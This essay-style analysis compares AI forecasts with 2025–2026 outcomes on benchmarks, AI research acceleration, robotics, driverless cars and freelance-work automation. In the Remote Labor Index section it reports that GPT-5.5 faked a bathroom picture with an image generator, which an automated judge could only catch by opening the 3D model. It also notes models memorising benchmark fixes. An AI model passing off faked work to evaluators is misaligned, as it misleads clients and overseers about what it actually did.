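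The FrontierMath forecast already looked slow by the end of 2025. The best score rose from 2% to 40.7% in 2025, and reaching 75% by the end of 2030 would take fewer than 7 points a year, less than a fifth of the 2025 rate. Progress could slow that much, since the remaining problems are the ones that existing models couldn't solve, and no one can show that the forecast was too high until 2030.

Events moved much faster on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Only one had been solved when LEAP's experts answered, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve another, or substantially assist in solving it, by 2040. One of the remaining six, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026, about a year after the forecasts came out.

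The experts had given this a 60% chance of happening within 15 years, so the result is consistent with their forecast, but it came surprisingly early. If the chance were the same every year, their forecast would imply only about a 6% chance in the first year. They probably expected AI to keep improving, which would make the chance in the first year even lower. The proof therefore fell within roughly the earliest 6% of the probability distribution implied by their forecast, though this distribution is a reconstruction and the experts didn't provide one.

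A quarter of the experts put the chance of the event by 2040 above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The low group was clearly too pessimistic about mathematics, but even the high group might not have expected a proof in 2026.

The question counted substantial assistance from AI, so it could resolve "yes" without AI doing all the work. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a long-standing problem of this kind was 2050. The proof came 24 years before that, although the respondents may have had a more independent AI in mind.

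### The AI Futures Project moves its dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2026 are mainly about when AI will take over software engineering and research. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved several of these dates earlier. One was the date for the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

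They had seen faster progress in coding than they expected, and shortened their estimates of the doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, so only part of his revision shows that progress was faster than he had forecast.

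These forecasters have also revised their timelines in both directions. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Lifland's median for a similar but slightly harder milestone was 2030. By the start of 2026 he expected the Automated Coder in early 2032, and the April 2026 revision moved his estimate back to roughly 2030. In August the project still judged that events were moving more slowly than in *AI 2027*.

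The largest revision came on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had put his median just before 2029.

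Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). Even in Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

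On this measure, progress was about five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In the project's February grading, the speed-up of AI research had been one of the scenario's least accurate predictions. This is a large change, but the underlying figures are uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for the same 80% share, its contribution is about 1.2 to 2.4 times, and the lower end would justify a much smaller change from the February assessment.

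Outsiders can't check much of the evidence either. Anthropic redacted most of the material METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR also reported that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation. Lifland and colleagues may have been right to change their minds, but their revised forecasts can't be judged yet because no company has reached any of the milestones whose dates they revised.

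*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a similar reading of METR's report. Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires overall progress to be about twice as fast as before AI contributed much. Cotra thought the company had already crossed it.

Cotra had been less confident about complete automation. In January, she gave a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 AI would do AI research so well that a company could dismiss its entire technical staff and lose only a quarter of its speed. Some other forecasters thought 10% was too high. With less than a month left, this will probably not happen. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.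 But this outcome would not mean that Cotra had overpredicted progress, because events given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten.

### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project also repeated their survey for 2026, asking about benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. The questions cover the whole year, so the forecasts can't be fully scored until after December 31.

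This survey should be easier to interpret than the previous one because of its timing. The AI Futures Project set a deadline of January 25, eleven days before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. o3 was announced partway through the 2025 survey, whereas everyone answered this one before the year's first large jump in METR's measurements. The invitation also told respondents that the previous year's forecasts had been about right on benchmarks, which gave them little reason to forecast faster progress.

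## Which benchmarks moved more slowly than predicted?

A benchmark moved more slowly than predicted if someone forecast a higher score for a stated date and the best system fell short on that date. A low score alone doesn't show this. If everyone expected scores to stay near zero for three years and they did, the forecasts were right, and the benchmark is no evidence against the claim that forecasters underpredict progress.

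A forecast is judged by the score on its target date. A forecast of 88% for December is too high if the December score is 81%, even if the score reaches 95% by June. The length of the delay is still worth recording, because a seven-point shortfall can take a few weeks or several years to close.

SWE-bench Verified clearly meets this standard. AI systems did badly at first on two other well-known benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and the ARC-AGI puzzles, but these mostly don't meet it because there is no firm forecast to compare with their scores.

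### SWE-bench Verified

The AI Digest survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%. *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The two forecasts are barely independent evidence, because Eli Lifland worked on both and they concern the same benchmark in the same year.

Some respondents explained their high forecasts by saying that coding problems suited reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Others expected AI companies to train specifically for this benchmark, because Anthropic often put it first in its announcements. Some also argued that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range, so they forecast close to 90%, where they thought scores would level off. Epoch AI considered all these arguments broadly right and found it slightly puzzling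 that scores fell short of the forecasts.

Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down to 80%, because separate analyses had put the share of faulty problems at only 5–10%. It had also run many models on the benchmark, and together they had solved 87% of the problems, although no single model had solved that many. Epoch AI thought the remaining possibilities were that models still couldn't solve some of the problems or that the result was due to chance.

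The faults were more common than those analyses suggested. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had serious faults.

About 49 of the 82 problems had tests that were too strict. In one, taken from the Python tool pylint, a correct repair fails unless it contains a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. About 26 others had tests for things the description left out. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests check for fixes to three.

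Scores in 2026 went well above 84%, which would be the approximate limit if no model could solve any of the 82 problems that OpenAI judged faulty. That limit would have made both forecasts impossible to meet. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives an average of 95.5% over five runs. A model with that score fails about 22 problems, so it must pass at least about 60 of the 82. Its score also exceeds the 87% figure, which was only the share of problems that earlier models had solved between them.

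A model can pass a test that requires an unstated name by guessing well or by having memorized the official fix, and OpenAI found signs of memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a parameter that the tests required but the problem did not state, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce official fixes or details of the problem text for some tasks.

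Memorisation may not explain most of the 2026 gains, however. An earlier preview of Mythos scored 93.9%, and *Section 6*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that its gains held at every threshold Anthropic used to filter out memorised problems, though Anthropic was checking its own model. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that Anthropic's memorisation screens for another model, Claude Opus 4.7, flagged some of the problems. Both findings can be true, because a model can remember some answers and still have improved on the rest.

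The faults didn't impose a ceiling, but they could still explain most of the survey's error. A score of 80.9% means about 404 solved problems. If 31 of those were among the 82 faulty ones, as with GPT-5.2, the model would have solved about 373 of the other 418, or 89%, close to the median forecast of 88%. The same adjustment raises the mid-2025 score from 74.5% to about 82%, which is still below the 85% in *AI 2027*.

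This is only a rough estimate, because the 31 problems come from one model and may not all be among the 82. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI never published its verdicts on individual problems, so outsiders can't calculate the exact figure.

The estimate also doesn't make the forecasts correct, because respondents were predicting the score on all 500 problems, and some were already known to be faulty. But the estimate suggests that they misjudged the benchmark more than they misjudged AI.

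The result also depended partly on the chance timing of releases. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in about six months, or about one point a month. At that pace it would have reached 88% around the end of July 2026, but the Mythos preview and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 88.6%, had both passed 88% by early June. If Anthropic had published the preview's 93.9% before the deadline, the same median forecast would have been about six points too low.

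### A faultier benchmark that moved faster

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in response to its audit, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in the public version of SWE-Bench Pro are broken. An automated review found 200 broken tasks out of 731, and human reviewers found 249.

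Even so, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, about seven points a month. Faulty problems alone therefore can't explain why progress on SWE-bench Verified was slow in late 2025. It was also slow because most of Verified's easy problems were already solved, leaving mainly the hard and faulty ones.

The Pro scores also confirm that the share of broken tasks doesn't set a maximum score. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%, but some broken tasks are easier to pass because their tests check too little and accept incomplete repairs. OpenAI's reviewers put 9.4% of the benchmark in that group.

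Without a dated forecast to compare against, the seemingly dramatic rise on SWE-Bench Pro isn't an example of underprediction, nor is slow progress on a benchmark an example of overprediction.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions, mostly at graduate level or beyond, contributed by nearly 1,000 specialists in fields from mathematics to classics. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, organised the exam and, with its contributors, described it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

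The organisers tried each question on leading models and accepted it only if the models failed. About 13,000 questions passed this check, from more than 70,000 attempts, and human reviewers then selected the best. The first scores were therefore low partly by design. GPT-4o got 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 got 8.0%, but we can learn little from those scores about how quickly AI was improving. The organisers also warn against inferring much from small changes near zero.

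The published version of "Humanity's Last Exam" gives no dated forecast. It says only that models have often gone from near-zero to near-perfect scores on a benchmark in a short time. An early version, from January 2025, said it was plausible that models could exceed 50% on the exam by the end of that year.

"Humanity's Last Exam" called it plausible that models could exceed 50% accuracy on its benchmark by the end of 2025. Without tools, they almost certainly didn't. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 25.3%, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, nearly four months after the deadline, scored only 41.4%. With tools such as web search, GPT-5.5 scored 52.2%, so the best result at the end of 2025 may have been close to 50%. A forecast that didn't specify whether tools were allowed would be hard to score.

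This is at most a weak case of overprediction, because a forecaster can call a result plausible without making it their median forecast. Someone who thinks a score of 50% is plausible might give it only a one-in-five chance, and would then expect a miss.

The delay was also short. By June 2026, Mythos 5 had reached 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, according to Anthropic. The earlier preview had scored 64.7% with tools, so progress on that version of the test had paused well below the maximum. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, now lists the exam as a legacy test on its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index.

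### ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet devised the ARC-AGI tests, visual puzzles meant to be unlike anything a system has seen before. In the first two versions, the system works out a rule from a few examples and applies it. The third version, launched in March 2026, consists of small interactive games with no stated rules or goal, which the system has to discover by playing.

The first version of ARC-AGI, released in 2019, is the strongest candidate for slow progress. Scores rose only gradually for about five years. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power.

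Calling those five years an overprediction, or the jump an underprediction, requires a forecast to compare them with. None of the benchmark questions that Steinhardt's group, the XPT's organisers or AI Digest scored was about ARC-AGI. Chollet's supporters expected it to resist language models for a long time, so its slow years may have surprised them very little. The ARC Prize, a yearly contest on these puzzles, has a target of 85%, but that isn't a forecast, because organisers can set a target without saying when they think anyone will reach it.

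The later versions fell much faster. ARC Prize's *Results*, the contest organisers' record of model scores, includes the following:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
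| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Version 3 went from under 8% to almost 100% in eight weeks. Some of that rise came from changes to the harness, the software that shows a model each game screen and passes on its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when the harness preserved the model's earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six with these settings.

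Scores still depended on the harness in September. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports a score of 62.7% with its standard harness, 37 points below the figure in the table. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's perfect score also required a special adapter from the provider.

A July forecast of 80% for the best score in early September would have been 17 points too high with the standard harness and 20 points too low with the more favourable setup. A forecast of 40% would have been too low with either. The score clearly rose quickly, but whether a less cautious forecast, such as 80%, was too high or too low would have depended on the rules.

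The contest results are harder to attribute to a company's special setup, because entrants run their systems offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that the winning score on version 2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that the best entry on version 3 scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry, built on an open model, that scored 75.56% on version 3's public leaderboard using a single graphics card for nine hours.

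Many smaller models still do very badly on version 3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 81.7% on version 2 but only 2.55% on version 3. Someone following only models of that size might conclude that scores on version 3 had barely risen.

### Other slow misses

Image classifiers scored below the median forecast on adversarial CIFAR-10 in 2022. Steinhardt's second-year scoring left out the benchmark, so it doesn't show whether robustness later caught up with the forecasts.

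Games are another candidate, because by 2023 AI had missed the 2016 survey's median dates for three of them. General models have since improved at games, and OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten Pokémon FireRed. But finishing a game is much easier than beating the best human players, so this doesn't settle the older forecasts.

The main cases can be sorted by what happened after the deadline:

| Forecast | Result at the deadline | Later result | Type of miss |
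|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 88% by the end of 2025 | 80.9% | 95.5% by June 2026 | Largely the benchmark's own errors, then a jump |
| SWE-bench Verified, 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | 95.5% by June 2026 | Partly the benchmark's own errors, then a jump |
| MATH, 73% by June 2023 (Steinhardt) | 69.6% | 84.3% within weeks | Ended by a jump |
| Humanity's Last Exam, over 50% "plausible" by the end of 2025 | Probably under 50% without tools | 59.0% by June 2026 | Not a firm forecast; ended by later gains |
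| Adversarial CIFAR-10, 70.4% by June 2022 | 66.6% | Not scored | Possibly still slow |
| Angry Birds, 2016 survey | Not reached by 2023 | Not scored | Possibly still slow |

No language, mathematics or code benchmark in the table is clearly still behind its forecast. The benchmarks that might still be behind test game playing and the recognition of altered images, and those are the ones that nobody has kept scoring.

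The best score on SWE-bench Verified passed the survey's forecast of 88% less than six months late, whereas AI passed the 2021 contest's MATH forecast for June 2025 at least two years early. But the MATH forecast was made almost four years ahead, and the survey's only one. MATH scores reached the predicted level in less than half the expected time, while SWE-bench Verified scores took up to 1.4 times as long as expected. *AI 2027* was further off than the survey relative to its lead time. It predicted in April 2025 that models would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified within a few months, but they still hadn't nine months later.

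## Did robots and AI agents at real work fall short of forecasts?

AI systems reached the scores predicted for SWE-bench Verified within about a year of the deadlines. Predictions about robots have missed by much more, sometimes because they were too cautious. Most of the best-known robot predictions are promises by company heads or the views of individual roboticists, and few came from panels whose forecasts were scored, like those that forecast MATH and FrontierMath.

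### Table-top tasks and household chores

Robots' benchmark scores depend heavily on the tasks. RLBench consists of short simulated tasks for one robot arm at a table, such as opening a drawer or stacking blocks. Researchers usually train the arm on demonstrations of the same tasks, then test it with the objects in new positions. The best method has reached 89.4%.

Stanford HAI's *BEHAVIOR Challenge Charts the Way Forward for Domestic Robotics* (2025) describes BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 whole chores in 50 simulated homes, gardens, offices and other settings with over 10,000 objects. One task is making a pizza, from preparing the dough to slicing the mushrooms, and a leader of the project called it one of the easier ones. A 2025 contest used 50 of the tasks, and the top team fully completed 12.4%.

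These two scores are closer than they look. A robot that succeeds at 89.4% of short tasks would complete 19 of them in a row, with no second chances, about 12% of the time. Real chores don't break up so neatly, but even a small failure rate at each step greatly lowers the chance of finishing a long task.

Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports what appears to be the BEHAVIOR result as a fact about humanoid robots. But the contest robots were simulated and the top prize was $1,000, so the score may not reflect what the best-funded companies can do. The score isn't a missed forecast either, because an organiser said before the contest that nobody knew whether existing systems were ready for such tasks.

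General-purpose models have since become much better at controlling simulated robots. Anthropic's November launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), mentions "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". On one of these evaluations, RoboDojo Sim, which tests the control of two simulated arms, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 29.8% (Hinchcliffe, 2026, *The Looming Labor Cliff*). Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the tasks differ too much from BEHAVIOR's to compare 64.9% with 12.4%.

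### What robots do reliably

Videos of robots are a poor guide to what they can do every day, because companies choose which attempts to show. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, looked for evidence of reliability, speed, cost and the ability to cope with new places and objects. They counted only robots that act without human control, and sorted 14 tasks by how far the best robot had got by February 2026:

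| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking varied items in warehouses; inspecting underwater pipes and cables |
| In limited real-world use | Delivering food; transporting a person inside a building |
| Working in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Severely limited even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
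| Only fragments shown | Assembling furniture; cooking simple meals |

Warehouse picking works more than 99% of the time, largely because the company can design the building around the robot. Moving from place to place also allows a fair amount of error. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but the same error would make it miss a glass it was reaching for.

Rivière and Denain consider speed less of a problem than transfer, the ability to handle objects and places that are new to the robot. In laundry, for example, one company's robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard, but towels are all much alike. A robot from another company, Physical Intelligence, succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans, which took it at least ten times as long as a person. Respondents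 to the 2016 AI Impacts survey had expected robots to be able to fold laundry by about the end of 2021.

Cost is a separate obstacle. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on just 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Someone could therefore have correctly predicted what robots would be able to do and still have predicted decades too early that they would replace workers. The 40-year figure is an extrapolation, and a cheap new design could make it as poor a forecast as the flat trend on MATH was just before Minerva.

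### Driverless cars

Company heads have greatly overpredicted progress on driverless cars. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reproduces 20 predictions that major executives made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true, even late.

Had those 18 promises been unbiased median forecasts on independent questions, the chance of missing every one in the same direction would be about 1 in 260,000. But executives who promise a date are also trying to attract customers, investors and staff, and no scoring system penalizes them for being wrong. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist for 50 years, notes that many Tesla buyers paid for self-driving software because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis. The list is good evidence that such promises are unreliable, but we can't infer from it what the same executives would have predicted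 in a contest with prizes for accuracy.

Tesla also fell short of its promises for 2025. Its service in Austin started with 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October its chief executive said it would have 500 cars in the city by the end of the year, but by November the plan was to double the fleet to 60. He had also wanted to expand to six other cities in 2025, and Tesla reached none of them.

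Waymo, Google's sister company, promised to add Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and added both, bringing its total to five American cities. It had been running a similar service for some time, so the promise was closer to a rollout schedule than a prediction about what the technology could do.

Forecasting panels whose predictions are scored generally expect less AI progress than company heads do. Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. A chief executive's failed promise therefore doesn't show that a panel of forecasters was too optimistic.

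### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published predictions with dates attached on January 1, 2018, and has graded them every year since. Many readers found them very pessimistic at the time, but he now thinks they were a little too optimistic overall.

Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "not before" a given year, so they are wrong only if the event happens earlier. "Not before 2028" is right if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. A long run of successes shows that Brooks was right to doubt people who gave earlier dates, but not that he knew when the events would happen.

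One of his predictions looks much too cautious. He wrote that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He had expected it to take at least 14 years, and it took no more than seven.

Brooks doesn't count this as a miss, because Waymo's cars sometimes ask remote staff for help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. But so many of them asked a human to confirm what to do that requests backed up and stationary cars blocked junctions. His objection is reasonable, since people in 2018 were promising cars that needed no such help.

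Brooks has not applied this standard consistently, though. In his mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he accepts services with remote help when judging another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. That prediction is almost certainly safe anyway, because Waymo planned to reach ten cities in 2026 and would then have to reach 50 within a year. If remote help is acceptable for that prediction, it should be acceptable for the 2032 one too. His remaining defence would be that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and often doesn't drop him at his door.

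Progress since then has been uneven. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and on July 4 its cars contributed to hours-long traffic jams across northern San Francisco.

### Home robots

Robots managed household tasks in demonstrations sooner than Benjie Holson, another roboticist, expected. In September 2025 he set 15 challenges for humanoid robots, such as opening a door with a key and spreading peanut butter on bread. Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within about three months. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

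The article's introduction makes his mistake sound larger than it was. According to the introduction, he expected the challenges to take years, but in the interview he says he expected a few easy ones in the first month or two, more over the next six months, and the hardest after a year to a year and a half. He was still wrong by a wide margin. He had assumed inserting a key would require a sense of touch, but the robot did it with cameras alone.

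Completing a challenge required much less of the robot than being a useful product would. Rivière and Denain report that it succeeded in only about 52% of its attempts on average, after the company collected up to nine hours of training data for most tasks. Holson warns that it might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He points out that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

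Brooks is more sceptical, and so far his forecast has held up. In 2018 he predicted that no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home before 2026, and that even an expensive product would not arrive before 2030. By mid-2026 he still knew of no such demonstration and thought the product dates might be too optimistic. He describes the homes in company videos as film sets with wide, clear walkways. One of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into real homes, so he knows the problem well, though he also has a reputation for scepticism to protect.

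The main robot predictions with a clear enough result to judge are:

| Prediction | Result | Direction of the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Executives, by 2017: 18 driverless-car predictions due by 2025 | None came true | Overpredicted |
| Tesla, October 2025: 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | Plan cut to about 60 by November | Overpredicted |
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis with free choice of stops before 2032 | Similar service in San Francisco by January 2025, with remote help | Underpredicted, unless remote help rules it out |
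| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis in 50 large US cities before 2028 | Five cities in 2025, ten planned for 2026 | None expected |
| Holson, 2025: hardest household challenges in 12 to 18 months | 11 of all 15 challenges in about three months | Underpredicted |

These predictions were not chosen to be representative, so counting the rows would not show whether forecasts generally run too high or too low. The two large overpredictions came from people with something to sell, and the underpredictions came from independent roboticists. LEAP should eventually provide a better test. The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about robotics in one of its waves before April 2026, but those forecasts are too recent to show whether the experts tend to predict too much or too little progress.

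### Programmers who expected AI to save them time

The best-known disappointment for AI agents at real work is METR's 2025 trial. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took about two hours on average.

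| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the trial | 24% less |
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

All three groups of forecasters predicted that AI would save time, but the programmers took longer with it. On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to take 76 minutes with it but took 119 on average, about 57% longer than they expected. The trial was small, and METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown may have been slight, but even a 2% slowdown is far from any of the forecasts.

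These people were misjudging existing tools, and the programmers were still misjudging them after weeks of use. Many reports of AI saving time rest on the same kind of impression. The trial gives good reason to distrust those impressions, but it can't show whether forecasts of AI progress are too high or too low, because nobody in it was predicting how fast AI would improve.

METR's follow-up trial, which began in August 2025, suggested that AI sped programmers up instead. Programmers who returned from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

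METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because by then some programmers were refusing to join a study that would make them work without AI, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it. The remaining tasks were therefore likely to be those where AI helped least, and METR redesigned the experiment because of this. In October 2026, METR estimated that AI had substantially sped up research at Anthropic, so the 2025 slowdown is now a finding about old tools, used on projects that the programmers already knew extremely well.

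### From six freelance projects to 99

The Remote Labor Index measures whether an AI agent can complete a whole piece of paid work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it because rapid progress on research benchmarks left it unclear how much AI could do in the economy. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI agents fail roughly one in three attempts, but on the Remote Labor Index the best agent at launch failed 97.5% of the projects.

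Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 projects from experienced Upwork freelancers, including architectural plans, animated videos, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

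| Agent | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, best at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Hinchcliffe reported the last two scores from comparisons that Anthropic published. Going from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year is four doublings, or one every three months. That pace can't continue for long, because the next doubling would take the score to 83%.

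Some of the increase comes from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the newer agents have up to 24 hours and a larger budget for each project. A second agent criticises the work and sends it back for revision. The original budget was $30 a project, but Fable 5 could spend up to $150. With a 15.8% success rate, each acceptable project would cost at most about $950, which is more than the freelancers' average price of $633. The actual cost would be lower if Fable 5 spent less than $150 on some projects.

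Forecasters expected a steep rise. In early February 2026, when the best score was about 4%, Manifold's play-money prediction market *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* implied a median of about 30% for the end of the year. The score of 41.3% shows faster progress than the median forecast, with a pace ratio of 1.43. But it is at about the 69th percentile of the market's forecast, which gave a score above 40% about a one-in-three chance.

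The question resolves only on official releases from the Center for AI Safety or Scale AI, so the result could still depend on whether they publish Anthropic's figure. If Fable 5's 15.8% were the highest official score on December 31, the outcome would be at about the 17th percentile, and the same forecast would be a clear overprediction.

The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* first reported Fable 5's score as 16.1%, based on only 218 of the 240 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before evaluators had tested the rest. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%, so the missing results didn't affect the ranking.

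Replacing the human evaluators would have mattered much more. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. But it scored newer models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% when human evaluators gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, which a judge could only discover by opening the underlying 3D model. A forecasting question that relied on the automated judge could have made an accurate forecast look far too low.

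The index also shows that forecasts based on METR's time horizon can be badly wrong outside software. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 4% of the freelance projects, although its 50% time horizon of about 12 hours was slightly longer than the median project. Someone who assumed that the horizon applied to all computer work might have expected it to complete roughly half. Agents' success on the index doesn't fall as projects get longer. They take minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but still fail at quick jobs such as writing down a piece of music by ear.

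### Whether slow results count against the claim

Most of the failures described here do not contradict the claim that forecasters underpredict benchmark scores, because they did not involve forecasts of benchmark scores. For example, an executive promised driverless taxis by 2020, and programmers thought AI was saving them time.

The failures do count against the broader claim that people underestimate AI in general. They also limit what we can infer when a benchmark forecast proves too low. AI that passes a test two years early won't necessarily take over the corresponding job two years early.

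The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark made of real paid work, so it does not fit neatly into either kind of prediction. Scores on it have risen rapidly, which makes it hard to argue that AI progresses quickly only on artificial tests. But it leaves out work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring and customer service, and work whose results take months to judge. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that its tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do all the work of a profession.

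A forecaster could have predicted in February 2026 that by December agents would score 30% on the index and companies would be giving them 30% of their freelance work. The first prediction would be too low if Anthropic's score counts, but the second could still be far too high, because clients also have to find the agent, explain what they want, check the result and trust it enough to pay.

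## Why would forecasts of benchmark scores err, and in which direction?

Benchmark scores usually follow an S-curve. They stay near zero while the tasks are too hard for every model, rise quickly through the middle, and level off near the maximum. A forecaster who ignores this shape will predict too little progress early on and too much later, even if AI improves at a steady rate.

### Steady progress, uneven scores

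Measuring scores in log-odds turns an S-curve into a straight line. For a score *p* between 0 and 1,

log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

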